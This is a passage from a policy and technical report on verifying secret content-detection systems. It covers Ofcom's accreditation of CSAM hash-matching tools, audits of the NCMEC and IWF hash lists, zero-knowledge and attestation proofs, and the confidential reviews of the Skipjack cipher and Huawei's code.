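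Ofcom rejected this, writing that even if it made developers use particular databases, it could not easily find out whether they had run the tests "honestly". Developers might also process the data before or after the test in ways that made their tool look more accurate. For instance, a developer who knew the test images could adjust the similarity threshold until the tool classified nearly all of them correctly, and then sell it with a different setting.

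The concession is accurate, but it applies at least as strongly to the audit that Ofcom chose. Under that audit, developers still run the tests or arrange for someone else to, and they also choose the data. If Ofcom cannot easily tell whether a developer ran a standard test honestly, it can tell no more easily with a test that the developer designed. A common database would at least have made the results comparable. Having an examiner run the tools on data that developers have never seen removes most of the problem, and some cryptographic proofs might let developers show that they ran a test as described. Later sections cover both.

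Ofcom may still test a tool before sending a notice. It will consider whether independent compatibility testing is appropriate, to help it judge whether the tool suits the service. This could be a better test than one at accreditation, because Ofcom would know the service, its users and its mix of content. But Ofcom has promised only to consider such testing, so a company could receive an order to use a tool that no public body had run.

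### What the audit leaves out of the pipeline

Several replies to the consultation asked whether a tool should be accredited separately from the rest of the pipeline. The NCA suggested that assessors might need to examine the whole process, because several tools working together could affect the result. Ofcom agreed that this is necessary but wants to do it when it considers a notice. An accredited hash function could therefore be used in pipelines with very different match thresholds, second-stage checks and amounts of human review. A company may comply with a notice by using the tool alone or with human moderators, so accreditation does not guarantee that a person looks at a match before the company removes the content.

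The hash list is also outside the scheme. Videntifier asked Ofcom to accredit high-quality databases alongside the tools. Another respondent said that outside databases had contained many wrong entries, including the database of the GIFCT, an industry body that shares hashes of terrorist material, and asked for more transparency about how entries are added. Ofcom replied that it accredits products, not databases, but that a notice could require a company to use particular databases, and it would consider their quality at that point. Of the five kinds of claim an auditor meets, accreditation therefore deals mainly with accuracy, and does not establish whether the list contains only what it should.

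Cyacomb, another maker of detection tools, argued that Ofcom had misread the word "technology" and that the Act might let Ofcom accredit hash matching in general, without assessing each product. Ofcom answered that Parliament had referred to a "kind of" technology elsewhere in the Act but not in section 121, and that accrediting a whole type could undermine the purpose of the standards. The outside tests support Ofcom on the second point. NeuralHash and PhotoDNA both match hashes, but they had very different error rates on the same portraits, and PhotoDNA's depended heavily on the similarity threshold.

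Cyacomb asked which changes a developer could make to an accredited product without losing accreditation, and Ofcom said it would decide when it sets the scheme up. PUBLIC proposed tying accreditation to a specific version, so a significantly changed version would need a new assessment before Ofcom could order its use. The old version would stay accredited for the rest of its accreditation period, which Ofcom had proposed to set at four years. Updates during that time could change a tool's error rates, as Apple's unannounced change to NeuralHash did when it increased false matches on blurred portraits.

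One respondent asked how Ofcom would treat tools that work less well on older phones with little memory. Ofcom pointed to its question about whether a tool works reliably on all relevant devices, where a developer can earn 1 point for testing only some of them. In on-device matching, the type of device can affect accuracy as well as speed, because different devices may compute slightly different hashes for the same picture.

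### Platforms, charities and civil liberties groups

The platforms mostly worried about being forced to use a third party's tool. X wanted continuous evaluation on its own service, and said that accrediting tools for encrypted services was inappropriate because scanning for specific content there would compromise the encryption. Some respondents argued that companies' in-house tools work best. Ofcom replied that a company whose own tools are effective enough is unlikely to need a notice. Google warned that developers would have to reveal methods that offenders could exploit, and that the danger would grow if Ofcom passed the assessment to a third party. It wanted any third-party assessor to prove that it had no ties to makers of detection tools and could protect the information it received.

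This secrecy also limits what the public can learn. Ofcom's annual report must cover tools that have passed or are under consideration, but its draft standards do not require anyone to publish the evidence or the false positive rates. An outsider would know that a tool had passed but not whether it wrongly flags one image in a thousand or one in a billion. Publishing the rate, its unit and the size of the test would help offenders very little.

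Two child protection charities, the NSPCC and the Internet Watch Foundation, wanted accreditation to come with a respected public mark that would encourage developers to apply. The foundation compared it to the BSI Kitemark, a British safety certificate. Ofcom declined because accreditation shows only that Ofcom could consider a tool for a notice. This was sensible, because a quality mark would suggest that someone independent had tested the product.

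Civil liberties groups, including Big Brother Watch and the Open Rights Group, objected that the audit does not assess harm to human rights. Respondents to an Open Rights Group campaign wanted Ofcom to count the risks created by the tools themselves, such as weaker encryption or attacks that rebuild pictures from hashes. One respondent cited a report from a seminar held by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the European Union's privacy watchdog, that described reliable detection in encrypted services as technically impossible without loss of privacy. Ofcom again replied that it would weigh rights and privacy when it considered a notice, because it would not know the service, the content and the tool until then. This is reasonable, because the same hash function is far less intrusive on a public forum than in private messages. But it means accreditation cannot reassure anyone about scanning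 private messages, the use critics fear most, and Ofcom says it considers accuracy "in the abstract".

### REPHRAIN's criteria

The Internet Society and another respondent pointed to an earlier British attempt to evaluate such tools. The government's Safety Tech Challenge Fund had paid for tools to prevent or detect CSAM in end-to-end encrypted services, and REPHRAIN, a British research centre on privacy and online harm, developed a framework for evaluating them. The framework's criteria included effective performance, robustness and scalability, fairness, and maintainability. Ofcom said these closely matched its own principles.

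REPHRAIN also included a formal human rights impact assessment, which Ofcom left out of accreditation. REPHRAIN could do this because it was evaluating tools for a specific use, detecting CSAM in encrypted messages. Ofcom's standards have to fit any service, so it will do the closest equivalent only when it considers a notice. REPHRAIN's approach is more useful for judging whether a tool is acceptable on encrypted phones, while Ofcom's is more useful for comparing tools for many purposes.

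### Error reports in EU law and filters built into phones

European Union law requires companies to report error figures for detection tools in use, but does not require the tools to pass a test first. A temporary 2021 regulation allowed messaging and email companies to scan voluntarily for CSAM, and required those that did to report the number and ratio of errors each year. The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms, requires companies to report indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Neither law sets a maximum error rate.

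Google asked Ofcom to align its scheme with the Digital Services Act's metrics, and Ofcom agreed that applicants could use those metrics as evidence. This would save work, and figures from real use can reveal problems that a developer's own tests miss. But assessors would have to convert the figures first, because company ratios like those Google and Meta reported under the 2021 regulation are not false positive rates as Ofcom defines them.

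The accreditation scheme would not cover the nudity filters that the British government wants built into phones. Ofcom can send a Technology Notice only to the provider of a search service or of a service on which users can encounter one another's content, and a filter in a phone's camera is part of neither. The filter would also have to recognise lawful nude pictures as well as illegal ones, while Ofcom's standards concern detecting terrorism and CSEA content. If ministers want a test standard for these filters, they will have to provide one in the legislation they have promised or adapt the accreditation scheme. PUBLIC noted that even within the scheme, Ofcom still had to decide whether to accept tools that estimate the age of people in sexual images.

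## Proving facts about a secret list or model

Two methods can give outsiders firmer evidence about a secret list or model than Ofcom's scheme does. Trusted people can examine it and report what they saw, or its owner can publish a mathematical proof of some fact about it. Inspectors have already examined the work of the two main curators, NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), but the proofs are still mostly at the research stage.

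### Inspecting the list by eye

In 2023 NCMEC commissioned what it calls the first outside audit of any CSAM hash list. Concentrix (2024), the content moderation company that won the contract, reports that nine moderators working at NCMEC's premises in Rochester, New York, reviewed all 538,922 images and videos behind the list. Each item received two separate reviews against the US federal definition of child pornography.

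The moderators agreed with NCMEC on 99.99 percent of the items and raised 59 exceptions. Fifty items and five cartoons did not meet the definition. Two videos were damaged, and in two other cases the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child. NCMEC removed all 59 within five working days. Excluding the four damaged or uncertain cases, about one entry in 9,800 was wrong.

NCMEC chose the auditor, Concentrix. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix donated the audit, valued at $300,000, and its moderators used NCMEC's review system and protocols. NCMEC did not intervene after the audit began.

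The pace is a bigger reason for caution. The audit ran for eight working weeks, from 16 October to 8 December 2023, although NCMEC calls it a three-month audit. Nine people made 1,077,844 reviews, or about 3,000 each per working day. They spent 40 to 65 percent of their week reviewing, so with eight-hour days they had four to six seconds per item, and 60 percent of the items were videos. That is long enough to recognise the abuse of a small child or notice an out-of-place protest photo, but very short for judging whether a teenager is 17 or 18.

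Two independent reviews could also have given an estimate of how many errors both missed. Suppose the first reviewers flagged 40 wrong entries, the second flagged 30, and 20 were on both lists. The first group caught two thirds of the second group's entries, so its 40 are probably about two thirds of all the errors, for a total of about 60. Together the groups found 50, so about ten would remain. Concentrix did not publish the overlap between its reviewers, so outsiders cannot make this estimate.

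The IWF has had shorter inspections. Hedley, Humphreys and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Independent Inspection Report 2019* that they had reviewed "a considerable number of images" over two days and found the judgments reasonable and consistent. In IWF's *Inspection Report 2022* (2022), a team also chaired by the retired High Court judge Sir Mark Hedley was satisfied with the overall consistency of decisions but did not say how many images it had checked. The team learned that quality assurance staff intervened in 8 to 10 percent of decisions, mostly over technical errors.

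| | NCMEC, 2023 | IWF, 2019 | IWF, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners | Nine commercial moderators | Judge, police auditor, security professor, psychologist | Judge, police specialist, security consultant, psychologist |
| Duration | Eight weeks | Two days | Two days |
| Images examined | All 538,922, twice | Number not given | Number not given |
| Result | 59 exceptions | Reasonable and consistent | Satisfied with consistency |
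| Who paid | The auditor, as a donation | Not stated; the IWF's board invited the team | Not stated; the IWF's board requested it |

The missing sample size matters because a small sample can miss many wrong entries. According to IWF's *Trustees’ Annual Report & Accounts* (2025), the list held 2,883,015 hashes at the end of 2024. If inspectors checked 300 images and found no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, by the rule of three. That would be about 29,000 wrong entries. The chance that their sample included one particular planted image would be about one in 9,600.

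A full review looks affordable. The NCMEC audit cost about 56 cents per item. At that price, reviewing every IWF entry twice would cost about $1.6 million, and reviewing the 317,101 images and videos that IWF's *Annual Report 2025* counts as added that year would cost under $180,000. The IWF's income in the year to March 2025 was £7.05 million, mostly from grants and about 210 members' subscriptions. Companies that use the list could therefore also pay for checking it.

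Complaints are a poor substitute for review because someone whose innocent photo is on a hash list has no way of finding out. Hedley and colleagues considered a failure to act on an illegal image the more serious error, because nobody can challenge it, whereas a person harmed by a wrong decision can appeal. But 54 of the 55 complaints they covered concerned blocked websites or pages, which owners notice when they disappear.

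Outsiders cannot confirm from either organisation's inspections that the list now in use is the one the inspectors saw. Concentrix's moderators looked at pictures, and its letter does not mention recomputing the hashes that companies receive. NCMEC could have had the auditors recompute those hashes and then published a root hash of them, like the one Apple planned to show in the iPhone's settings. Later additions would change the root hash, but a curator can keep the entries in an append-only log and prove that each new version contains the audited one.

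### Proofs that named groups approved the list

Levy and Robinson proposed combining inspection with cryptography. Child protection organisations would agree on one consistent list, which they could attest to publicly and have audited privately. They thought this would need only a small change in how the organisations work, but expected the legal and policy problems to be harder.

*Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) presents protocols that give the public three checks on a system like Apple's. Outside groups can certify that they approve the hash list, the company can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on it, and users whose photos the system wrongly matched eventually find out.

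Certification uses digital signatures. Each group has a secret number a and publishes the point a·G, using the same kind of elliptic curve arithmetic as Apple's protocol. To approve a list with root hash m, the group publishes a·H(m). Nobody without a can produce that point, but anyone can check it against a·G. These are called BLS signatures, and they are used in the research code *public-verification* (2021) from CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton. They can be added together, so if ten groups sign the same root, a phone needs to check only one combined signature of less than 100 bytes.

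A signature on the original list is not enough, because phones receive the blinded table. The signers, or a further proof, must show that the table was built from the signed list and that Apple has not hidden real entries in its filler cells.

In a design by Google researchers (Thomas, Meiklejohn and colleagues, 2023), curators sign entries, and a Merkle tree lets auditors check that the list is consistent. To prove that one entry is among 2.9 million, the owner supplies the 22 neighbouring values on the path from the entry to the root, about 700 bytes. The signatures also make curators accountable, because if a wrong entry is found, its signature identifies who approved it. The design uses cryptographic hashes to avoid false matches, so even the smallest edit to a picture would prevent a match.

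A group's signature is useful only to the extent that the group knows what it signed. Few groups are legally allowed to look at the images, so a civil liberties organisation could approve the procedure but not the content. Most of the groups that could check the content already curate the lists, and a government able to pressure two curators could also pressure them as signers.

### Proofs that a lawful picture is not on the list

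Apple's design would let it prove that a particular photo is not on the secret list, without relying on anyone's judgment of the list. For a newspaper photo with hash y, Apple would multiply the point H(y) by its secret number α and publish the result, Z = α·H(y), with a short standard proof that Z was computed correctly. Anyone could then look in the two cells of the table where y could sit. If neither contains Z, the photo is not on the list.

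Apple still has to show that it used the real α, the one behind the public point L = α·G, because another number would give a Z that appears nowhere in the table. It picks a random number k and publishes A = k·G and B = k·H(y). It then derives a challenge c by running all the published values through a cryptographic hash, so it can't choose c to suit itself. Its answer is s = k + c·α, and anyone can check that

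s·G = A + c·L

s·H(y) = B + c·Z

If Apple had used a different number for Z, only one challenge out of roughly 10⁷⁷ would satisfy both equations. The answer s does not reveal α because the random k masks it.

Scheffler and colleagues call their protocols practical and efficient, which seems right because each proof takes about 100 bytes and a few operations on the curve. A newspaper with a million archive photos would receive about 100 megabytes of proofs, which an ordinary computer could check within minutes.

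The proof covers only the exact hash submitted. A curator who wanted to find copies of a protest photo could list a slightly cropped version with a different hash, and the proof for the original would still succeed. To guard against this, a newspaper would have to ask about many versions of each picture. Apple also can't produce the proof if the photo happens to share its hash with a real abuse image, and outsiders can't tell this innocent collision from a planted entry.

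Apple also could not answer every request, because an offender could submit an illegal picture and learn whether investigators know of it. Somebody therefore has to decide which pictures qualify as lawful. The people most at risk, such as dissidents, may not want to ask, because they would have to give Apple the private photo or its hash, which is nearly as sensitive. The method works best for published pictures that many people would expect a government to target.

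### Telling people about false matches

In Apple's protocol the phone never learns whether a photo matched. The company could tell the user later, but a dishonest company might keep quiet. For a proof, it could rely on the two values the phone computed for each photo, Q, which it sends, and S, which it keeps. Apple's equations give

S − α·Q = β·(P − α·H(y))

where P is the point the phone found in the table and β is the phone's random number. The right-hand side is zero only if the photo matched. If Apple later published α·Q with the kind of proof just described, the phone could compare it with a stored copy of S and see for itself.

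Apple could not notify users of every match, because an offender would learn which pictures are on the list. Scheffler and colleagues limit notification to false positives and allow it to be delayed. Someone therefore has to decide which matches were false. If a reviewer clears a family photo, its owner is eventually notified, but if officials have coerced both the curators and the reviewers, a protest photo counts as a correct match and its owner is not notified.

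Notices would still provide evidence that no laboratory test can. Users could report them to a newspaper or a regulator, and the total would give a rough count of innocent accounts that reached review. With a match threshold like Apple's, the count would miss accounts with too few false matches to reach the threshold.

Scheffler and colleagues accept that technology alone cannot fully settle whether to trust the list or the software. Their protocols did not lead Apple to revive its plan.

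### Proofs about a secret model

The proofs so far concern entries in a table. When the secret is a classifier or a neural hash function, an auditor wants evidence that the model produced the vendor's reported score on certain pictures. The vendor commits to the model's weights, runs the test, and publishes the score with a zero-knowledge proof that the committed weights produced it. A later section describes a physical version of this idea for inspecting nuclear warheads.

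It may seem odd that anyone could check a long computation without repeating it. Most of the work in a neural network is multiplying tables of numbers, and a random test catches errors in multiplication cheaply. Suppose a vendor says that

(1 2; 3 4) × (5 6; 7 8) = (19 22; 43 51)

where semicolons separate rows. The checker picks a random column of numbers, say (1, 2). Multiplying it by the second table gives (17, 23), and multiplying that by the first gives (63, 143). The vendor's answer times (1, 2) gives (63, 145), so the answer is wrong (the last entry should be 50). For large tables this takes far less work than redoing the multiplication. If the random numbers come from a large enough range, a wrong answer almost never passes. A full proof adds machinery that hides the weights and ties every step to the commitment.

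*Verifiable Evaluations of Machine Learning Models Using zkSNARKs* (South et al., 2024) presents such proofs for models with private weights and public test data. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit et al., 2024) also proves that the committed weights came from training on a committed dataset. Its method keeps the weights and data secret but not the model's architecture.

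Proving a result usually takes thousands of times more computing than producing it. Perceptual hash networks are small because they have to run on phones, which reduces the computing needed per image, but an auditor needs a large sample. The table shows how long one machine would need to prove the results for three million innocent images, a sample that could support a false match rate below one per million.

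| Time to prove one image | Test of three million images | One account with 30 matches |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 35 days | 30 seconds |
| 1 minute | 5.7 years | 30 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 57 years | 5 hours |

A vendor can divide the work among many machines. At a minute per image, a thousand machines would finish the test in about two days. Proving only a random part of the test would take less computation but would probably miss rare errors. If a vendor hid five false matches among three million results and the auditor demanded proofs for a random 10,000, the chance of catching any of the five would be about one in 60.

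### Covering a secret second-stage check

Apple's second hash is the obvious candidate for such a proof because outsiders could not check anything about it. A vendor could apply such a proof to this type of check in four steps.

1. The vendor publishes a commitment to the function, its weights, its list and its similarity threshold. From then on it can't change any of them unnoticed.
2. An examiner assembles test pictures that the vendor has never seen, and publishes a commitment to them, so that the examiner can't change the test afterwards either.
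3. The examiner hands over the pictures. The vendor runs the committed function on them and publishes the number of false matches, with a proof.
4. In daily use, the vendor attaches a proof to each confirmed match, showing that the committed function confirmed it.

The order of the steps matters because, in the usual form of these proofs, whoever makes the proof must know the input, so the vendor sees the test pictures in step 3. This doesn't compromise the test if the function is already fixed. But the vendor could tune the next version to those pictures, so each new version needs new ones. Only a test for missed matches would need illegal pictures.

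This would largely address Ofcom's concern that developers might not run a standard test honestly, because the examiner would choose the pictures and the vendor could not swap the model or misreport the count.

The examiner should test the second hash on innocent pictures that the first hash wrongly matches, since the second hash exists to catch these. If it rejected all of 1,000 such pictures, the rule of three would put its failure rate on pictures of this kind below 0.3 percent with 95 percent confidence. This bound would not apply to pictures made by someone who had obtained the second hash and could design them to match under both.

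Step 4 would require little computation, because few accounts reach the second stage. A regulator or a court would be best placed to check these proofs, since publishing them would reveal which accounts the company had flagged. The proof must also concern the right image, or a company could run the function on one image and report another. To prevent this, the phone could include in each voucher a commitment to the low-resolution copy it sends.

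The proof may apply to a slightly different function from the one in use. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so the vendor has to round the weights, and rounding can change a hash. The vendor can avoid the problem by using the rounded version on its servers too.

### Remote attestation as a cheaper substitute

Companies already use remote attestation on a large scale to make promises about secret server processing. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, for example, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone. Apple promises that the servers keep no user data and cannot link a request to an account. When a server starts, its hardware computes a cryptographic hash of the software and signs the hash. The phone checks the signature and looks for the hash in a public log of approved releases. It encrypts the request only to a server that passes both checks.

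SecurityWeek reported that Apple lets researchers run those releases in a virtual environment on a Mac and provides tools for checking that the log is consistent. Apple also published the source code of some components, including the one that verifies attestations, and pays people who find flaws. But it does not offer reproducible builds, so researchers have to work from the compiled program to learn what most of the software does.

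Attestation identifies the software but does not cover how a company runs its data centres. To address this, Apple (2026) published an examination by the accounting firm Ernst & Young of whether Apple's controls over the system operated effectively from May 2025 to April 2026. The examination covers a whole year and not just one release, but its standard is "reasonable assurance", and readers see the accountants' opinion without most of the evidence.

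WhatsApp's Private Processing uses the same approach to summarise messages with an AI model on Meta's servers. Meta commissioned the security firm NCC Group to audit it in January 2025, according to CyberInsider (2025). The auditors spent 115 person-days and made 21 findings. Meta fixed 16, had a fix pending for one low-risk finding and formally accepted the risk of the other four.

Meta fixed three notable flaws during the audit, each of which would also undermine an attested second-stage check. The protected servers opened unnecessary network connections, which someone could have used to take data out secretly. The system did not check that its attestation evidence was recent, so an attacker could have kept running an old version with known weaknesses. Users' phones received encryption keys directly from Meta, which could have sent malicious keys to chosen people. Because of this last flaw,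 attestation had not ensured equal treatment for every user, one of the assurances Meta had set out to provide.

These flaws were in the parts around the attestation, and auditors needed inside access to find them. Even after the fixes, users must still place some trust in Meta and its chip suppliers. According to CyberInsider, Meta controls important signing keys, has not published all the programs that run the service, and relies on secret firmware from the chipmakers AMD and NVIDIA that outsiders cannot fully audit.

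A zero-knowledge proof does not require trust in the hardware, because a false statement would fail the check whatever hardware produced it. But attestation adds very little computing, so it suits systems that handle millions of requests. A vendor could combine them by proving the test score once and then using attestation to show that the servers still run the committed function. For a second-stage check, the phone would also have to encrypt each low-resolution copy so that only an attested server could open it. In Apple's 2021 design, any server with the right keys could have opened the copies, so an attestation would not have stopped Apple from opening them elsewhere.

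### Test data and hidden functions

A proof can be valid even if the test behind it is misleading. In the outside tests, NeuralHash made no false matches on pictures without people but many on heavily blurred portraits. Apple could have proved either result in zero knowledge, and a reader who saw only the first would have misjudged the risk to someone whose library is full of faces. A proof therefore needs a description of the test pictures, preferably from the person who chose them, and results broken down by type of picture. Even then, it would cover only pictures taken before the test.

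Proofs about test results also cannot rule out that the model has another function, such as the concealed second purpose in the research that Hawkes and colleagues cite. Cryptographers have shown that, for some types of model, whoever trains the model can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. A commitment to such a model would fix the backdoor in place along with the rest of it.

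With the proof of training that Waiwitlikhit and colleagues propose, a vendor could show that a committed dataset and a published procedure produced the weights. This would rule out a hidden function added by editing the weights afterwards. The vendor could still have introduced one through the training data, so somebody would need to inspect that data. For a classifier of abuse images, this would again have to be one of the few organisations permitted to hold such images.

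Limiting what the component can do gives more reliable protection. If a second-stage check receives only pictures that the first stage has matched, and can only answer yes or no, a hidden function in it can wrongly clear a guilty account or confirm a false match, but it cannot search the rest of the library. A hidden function in the first-stage hash is more dangerous because it sees every photo. But to report anything, it would still have to produce enough codes on the approved list to pass the match threshold.

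## Secret designs shown to chosen experts: the Skipjack cipher and Huawei's source code

Zero-knowledge proofs about secret models are still mostly experimental, so owners of secret designs usually rely on an older method, confidential review, in which a few chosen experts see the design and may publish their verdict but not the design itself. Apple's offer to let an auditor check its hash list on its campus was an example. The US government used the method in 1993 for the Skipjack cipher, and the British government used it from 2010 for telecoms equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei. Both cases are old enough for outsiders to judge the results.

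### Five experts and a classified cipher

In April 1993 the US government announced a plan for Clipper chips, which would encrypt phone calls and other sensitive communications but let police with legal authority read them. The National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence agency, had designed the cipher, Skipjack, and classified it as secret. Each chip would have its own key, and two escrow agents would each hold one part of it. The chip would attach a law enforcement access field to every communication, and with the agents' help, officials could use this field to recover the key to that communication.

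The government kept the cipher secret for two reasons. Manufacturers who knew the cipher could build compatible devices without the access field, and foreign analysts could learn techniques that the NSA also used to protect classified data. To reassure buyers, the government promised that outside experts would study the cipher and report publicly. It invited eleven, on condition that they obtained a security clearance and did not reveal the cipher's workings, and six declined.

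The five experts who accepted published their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). Ernest Brickell worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a government nuclear weapons laboratory, and Dorothy Denning at Georgetown University. Stephen Kent came from BBN Communications, Walter Tuchman from Amperif, and David Maher from AT&T, where he was working on a secure telephone that used the chip.

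The five reviewers met for three days in June and three in July, and dated their report 28 July, 37 days after the first meeting. Even if they had all worked full time, they would have spent about half a working year on the review in total. They wrote that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would take many years of work, so they mainly reviewed how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. NSA staff told them that dozens of analysts had tried to break Skipjack, many for at least a year. The head of that team believed that nobody could do better than try every key.

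The review also included tests, which Denning ran on an NSA supercomputer with programming help from the agency's staff and suggestions from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer. Skipjack's output looked random and showed no correlation with the key or the message. Denning also examined whether differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a difference between two messages affects their encrypted forms, could break the cipher, and the reviewers concluded that it could not. Kent compared Skipjack with classified NSA ciphers he already knew.

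They reached three conclusions. The first was that trying every key would remain impractical for 30 to 40 years. They compared Skipjack's 80-bit key with the 56-bit key of DES, the standard civilian cipher, which nobody had yet publicly broken:

2⁸⁰ / 2⁵⁶ = 2²⁴ ≈ 17 million

If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years to offset the 24 extra bits in Skipjack's key, so breaking Skipjack in 2029 would cost what breaking DES cost in 1993. The reviewers also saw no significant risk of a shortcut attack and concluded that the cipher's strength did not depend on its secrecy.

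### How the verdict held up

The president had asked only for an assessment of the algorithm. The reviewers decided to look at the whole system, because its security depended on every part, but they left the access field, the escrow arrangements and the chips' resistance to tampering for a final report. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, reported a weakness in the access field, a part the interim report had not covered.

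The government published Skipjack's description on 24 June 1998. Eight days later, in *Cryptanalysis of SkipJack-3XOR in 2^20 time using 2^9 chosen plaintexts*, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998) broke a version with three of the cipher's 320 XORs removed. XORs are simple operations that combine two strings of bits. An attacker who could have 512 chosen messages encrypted could break this version in about a million steps. Within months, Biham, Biryukov and Adi Shamir had an attack on 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, or repeated scrambling steps, but it was only slightly faster than trying every key.

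The reviewers' conclusion about shortcut attacks held up for at least a decade, during which nobody published a working attack on all 32 rounds. Their forecast about trying every key also looks sound. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, used a purpose-built machine to find a DES key in under three days. At the same speed, the machine would have needed about 100,000 years to find a Skipjack key. The reviewers' boldest claim was that the cipher's strength did not depend on secrecy, and publishing the design tested that directly.

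Still, one round is a thin margin. Either the NSA knew how far such attacks could go and used as many rounds as it needed, or it was lucky that they fell one round short. Readers of the 1993 report could not tell which, because the reviewers judged the full cipher without saying how many rounds the best known attack could break.

Readers also had no good way to tell whether the cipher was sound or the review lenient. They had the experts' names, their conclusions and a summary of their tests, but could not repeat the tests without the cipher. An anonymous commenter on the Interesting People mailing list complained that the reviewers were "at best, cryptographers" and asked whether any of them was a cryptanalyst, someone who specialises in breaking ciphers. This was unfair to Brickell, who had published attacks on several ciphers in the 1980s, but the worry behind it was reasonable. The government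 promoting the chip had picked the experts, and they did their tests on its machines with its staff. The verdict was right, but that does not show that the procedure would have caught a bad cipher.

Buyers also could not check that a chip contained the cipher the five experts had examined. Removing three XORs greatly weakens Skipjack, but until the design was published in 1998, users had nothing to compare a chip's output with. After that, anyone could encrypt a message on a chip and on an ordinary computer and see whether the results matched.

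### A centre for reading Huawei's code

The British review was much larger. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government, because phone companies were using its equipment in networks the country depends on. Huawei owned the centre, which worked within a budget agreed with the company. Its staff, 38 at the end of 2018, needed the same level of security clearance as intelligence service members. They studied Huawei's source code, tested its products and reported flaws to the phone companies, to Huawei and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ.

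From 2014 an oversight board reported on the centre every year to the prime minister's National Security Adviser. The head of the NCSC chaired the board from the agency's early years, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. If members disagreed, the chair could decide. Each year the accountants Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could hire, spend and report without interference from Huawei's headquarters. The NCSC, not Ernst & Young, reviewed the centre's technical work.

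### Linking reviewed code to running code

The centre's staff read source code, the text that programmers write. A network runs program files compiled from that text, and Huawei compiled its files in China. A phone company could therefore have learned nothing about its equipment from even a perfect review of the source code unless someone could show that the running files were compiled from the reviewed code.

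Auditors can check whether the file in use was built from the reviewed code by compiling that code again and comparing the two files. The files often differ for innocent reasons. Compilers may insert the date or a folder name, and different versions of a compiler produce different instructions. If the files differ in 40 bytes, the differences could all be dates, but in a photo scanner one of them could be a match threshold changed from 30 to 3, so the auditor has to explain every differing byte.

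In the weaker form of this check, called binary equivalence, the files may differ as long as the auditors can account for the differences. A reproducible build removes the need to explain differences. The developer keeps the compiler, the settings and everything else that could affect the result the same, so the same source code always produces exactly the same file. The auditor then only needs to compare cryptographic hashes of the two files. This works for secret code too, because a reviewer can build the program in private and publish the hash. Anyone who can extract the file from a device can then check it against that hash without seeing the source.

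Rebuilding also shows whether the reviewers received everything. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2018* (2018), the board had reported a year earlier that Huawei's headquarters was sending the centre only part of the code in its main store, and that repeated builds of the same product gave inconsistent results. Huawei sent all the code again during 2017, and every new package contained more than the one it replaced.

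The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) warned that a successful match gives no assurance about the quality or security of the software. If someone had tampered with the compiler, two builds made with it could also match while containing the same hidden change.

### The board's findings, year by year

In its *2016 Annual Report* (2016), the HCSEC Oversight Board still told the National Security Adviser that any risks from Huawei's involvement in critical networks had been "sufficiently mitigated". From 2018 the board offered only "limited assurance", citing the missing link between source code and program files as a main reason.

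| Report (year covered) | Products evaluated | Link between source code and program files | Overall assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 (2017) | 27 | One product built repeatably, not yet in use | Limited |
| 2019 (2018) | 39 | Checks on four pilot products unfinished | Limited |
| 2020 (2019) | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited |
| 2021 (2020) | 24 | Eight builds met expectations | Summary no longer uses the phrase |

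In 2018 the board expected every product in British networks to have a repeatable build by the middle of 2020. A year later that plan had stalled. No phone company had been able to install the one successful build, for a piece of broadband equipment, because it depended on other versions they did not have. The centre traced the wider failure to Huawei's build process, in which build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds and some compilers did not always give the same output. The NCSC and the centre agreed that it would be better to redesign the process from scratch than to keep trying to match files one by one.

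The 2019 findings covered the code as well as the builds. The centre had reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to phone companies in the previous year. In one version of Huawei's 4G base station software, reviewers found 70 complete copies of a common encryption library, in four different versions. A later version had six copies but still contained code with ten publicly known flaws, some dating back to 2006. Reviewers also found lines that redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so anyone who trusted the function's name would have misjudged the code. The NCSC blamed the defects on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them.

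The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) reported the first real success, with eight builds matched to their source code. But the board called this a "bespoke project", and the NCSC had no confidence that Huawei would keep it up. Four phone companies were using five versions of the same 5G base station, and the centre had to examine each one. It also found critical flaws in broadband equipment, and Huawei's repair introduced another major problem. In at least one case that year, the centre delayed giving Huawei the full details of a flaw so that British networks could protect themselves first.

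The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) praised progress on specific problems, including binary equivalence, but found no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software. The board also reported that a contractual matter had threatened the centre's independence by limiting, in practice, the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre analysed. It insisted that no contract should do so. Huawei had been late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware requested that year, though the board was satisfied that this had not hurt the centre's work.

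By then politics had overtaken the review. US sanctions announced in May 2020 would force Huawei to change its components, and the NCSC feared it could no longer give enough assurance about some products. In July 2020 the UK government decided to remove Huawei from 5G networks, and its *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022) gave 35 phone and broadband companies until the end of 2027 to do so. In June 2024 TelcoTitans reported in *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* that the technology department had replaced the oversight board with "stronger departmental governance arrangements".

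Outsiders have since lost the annual report, their main view of the process. When someone asked which companies had broken the 2022 order, Ofcom (2026) replied that it collected some related information but that the department would hold the answer. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) describes proposed powers, adapted from those used against Huawei, that would let ministers bar a supplier from critical industries without naming it.

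### The case for confidential review, and its weak points

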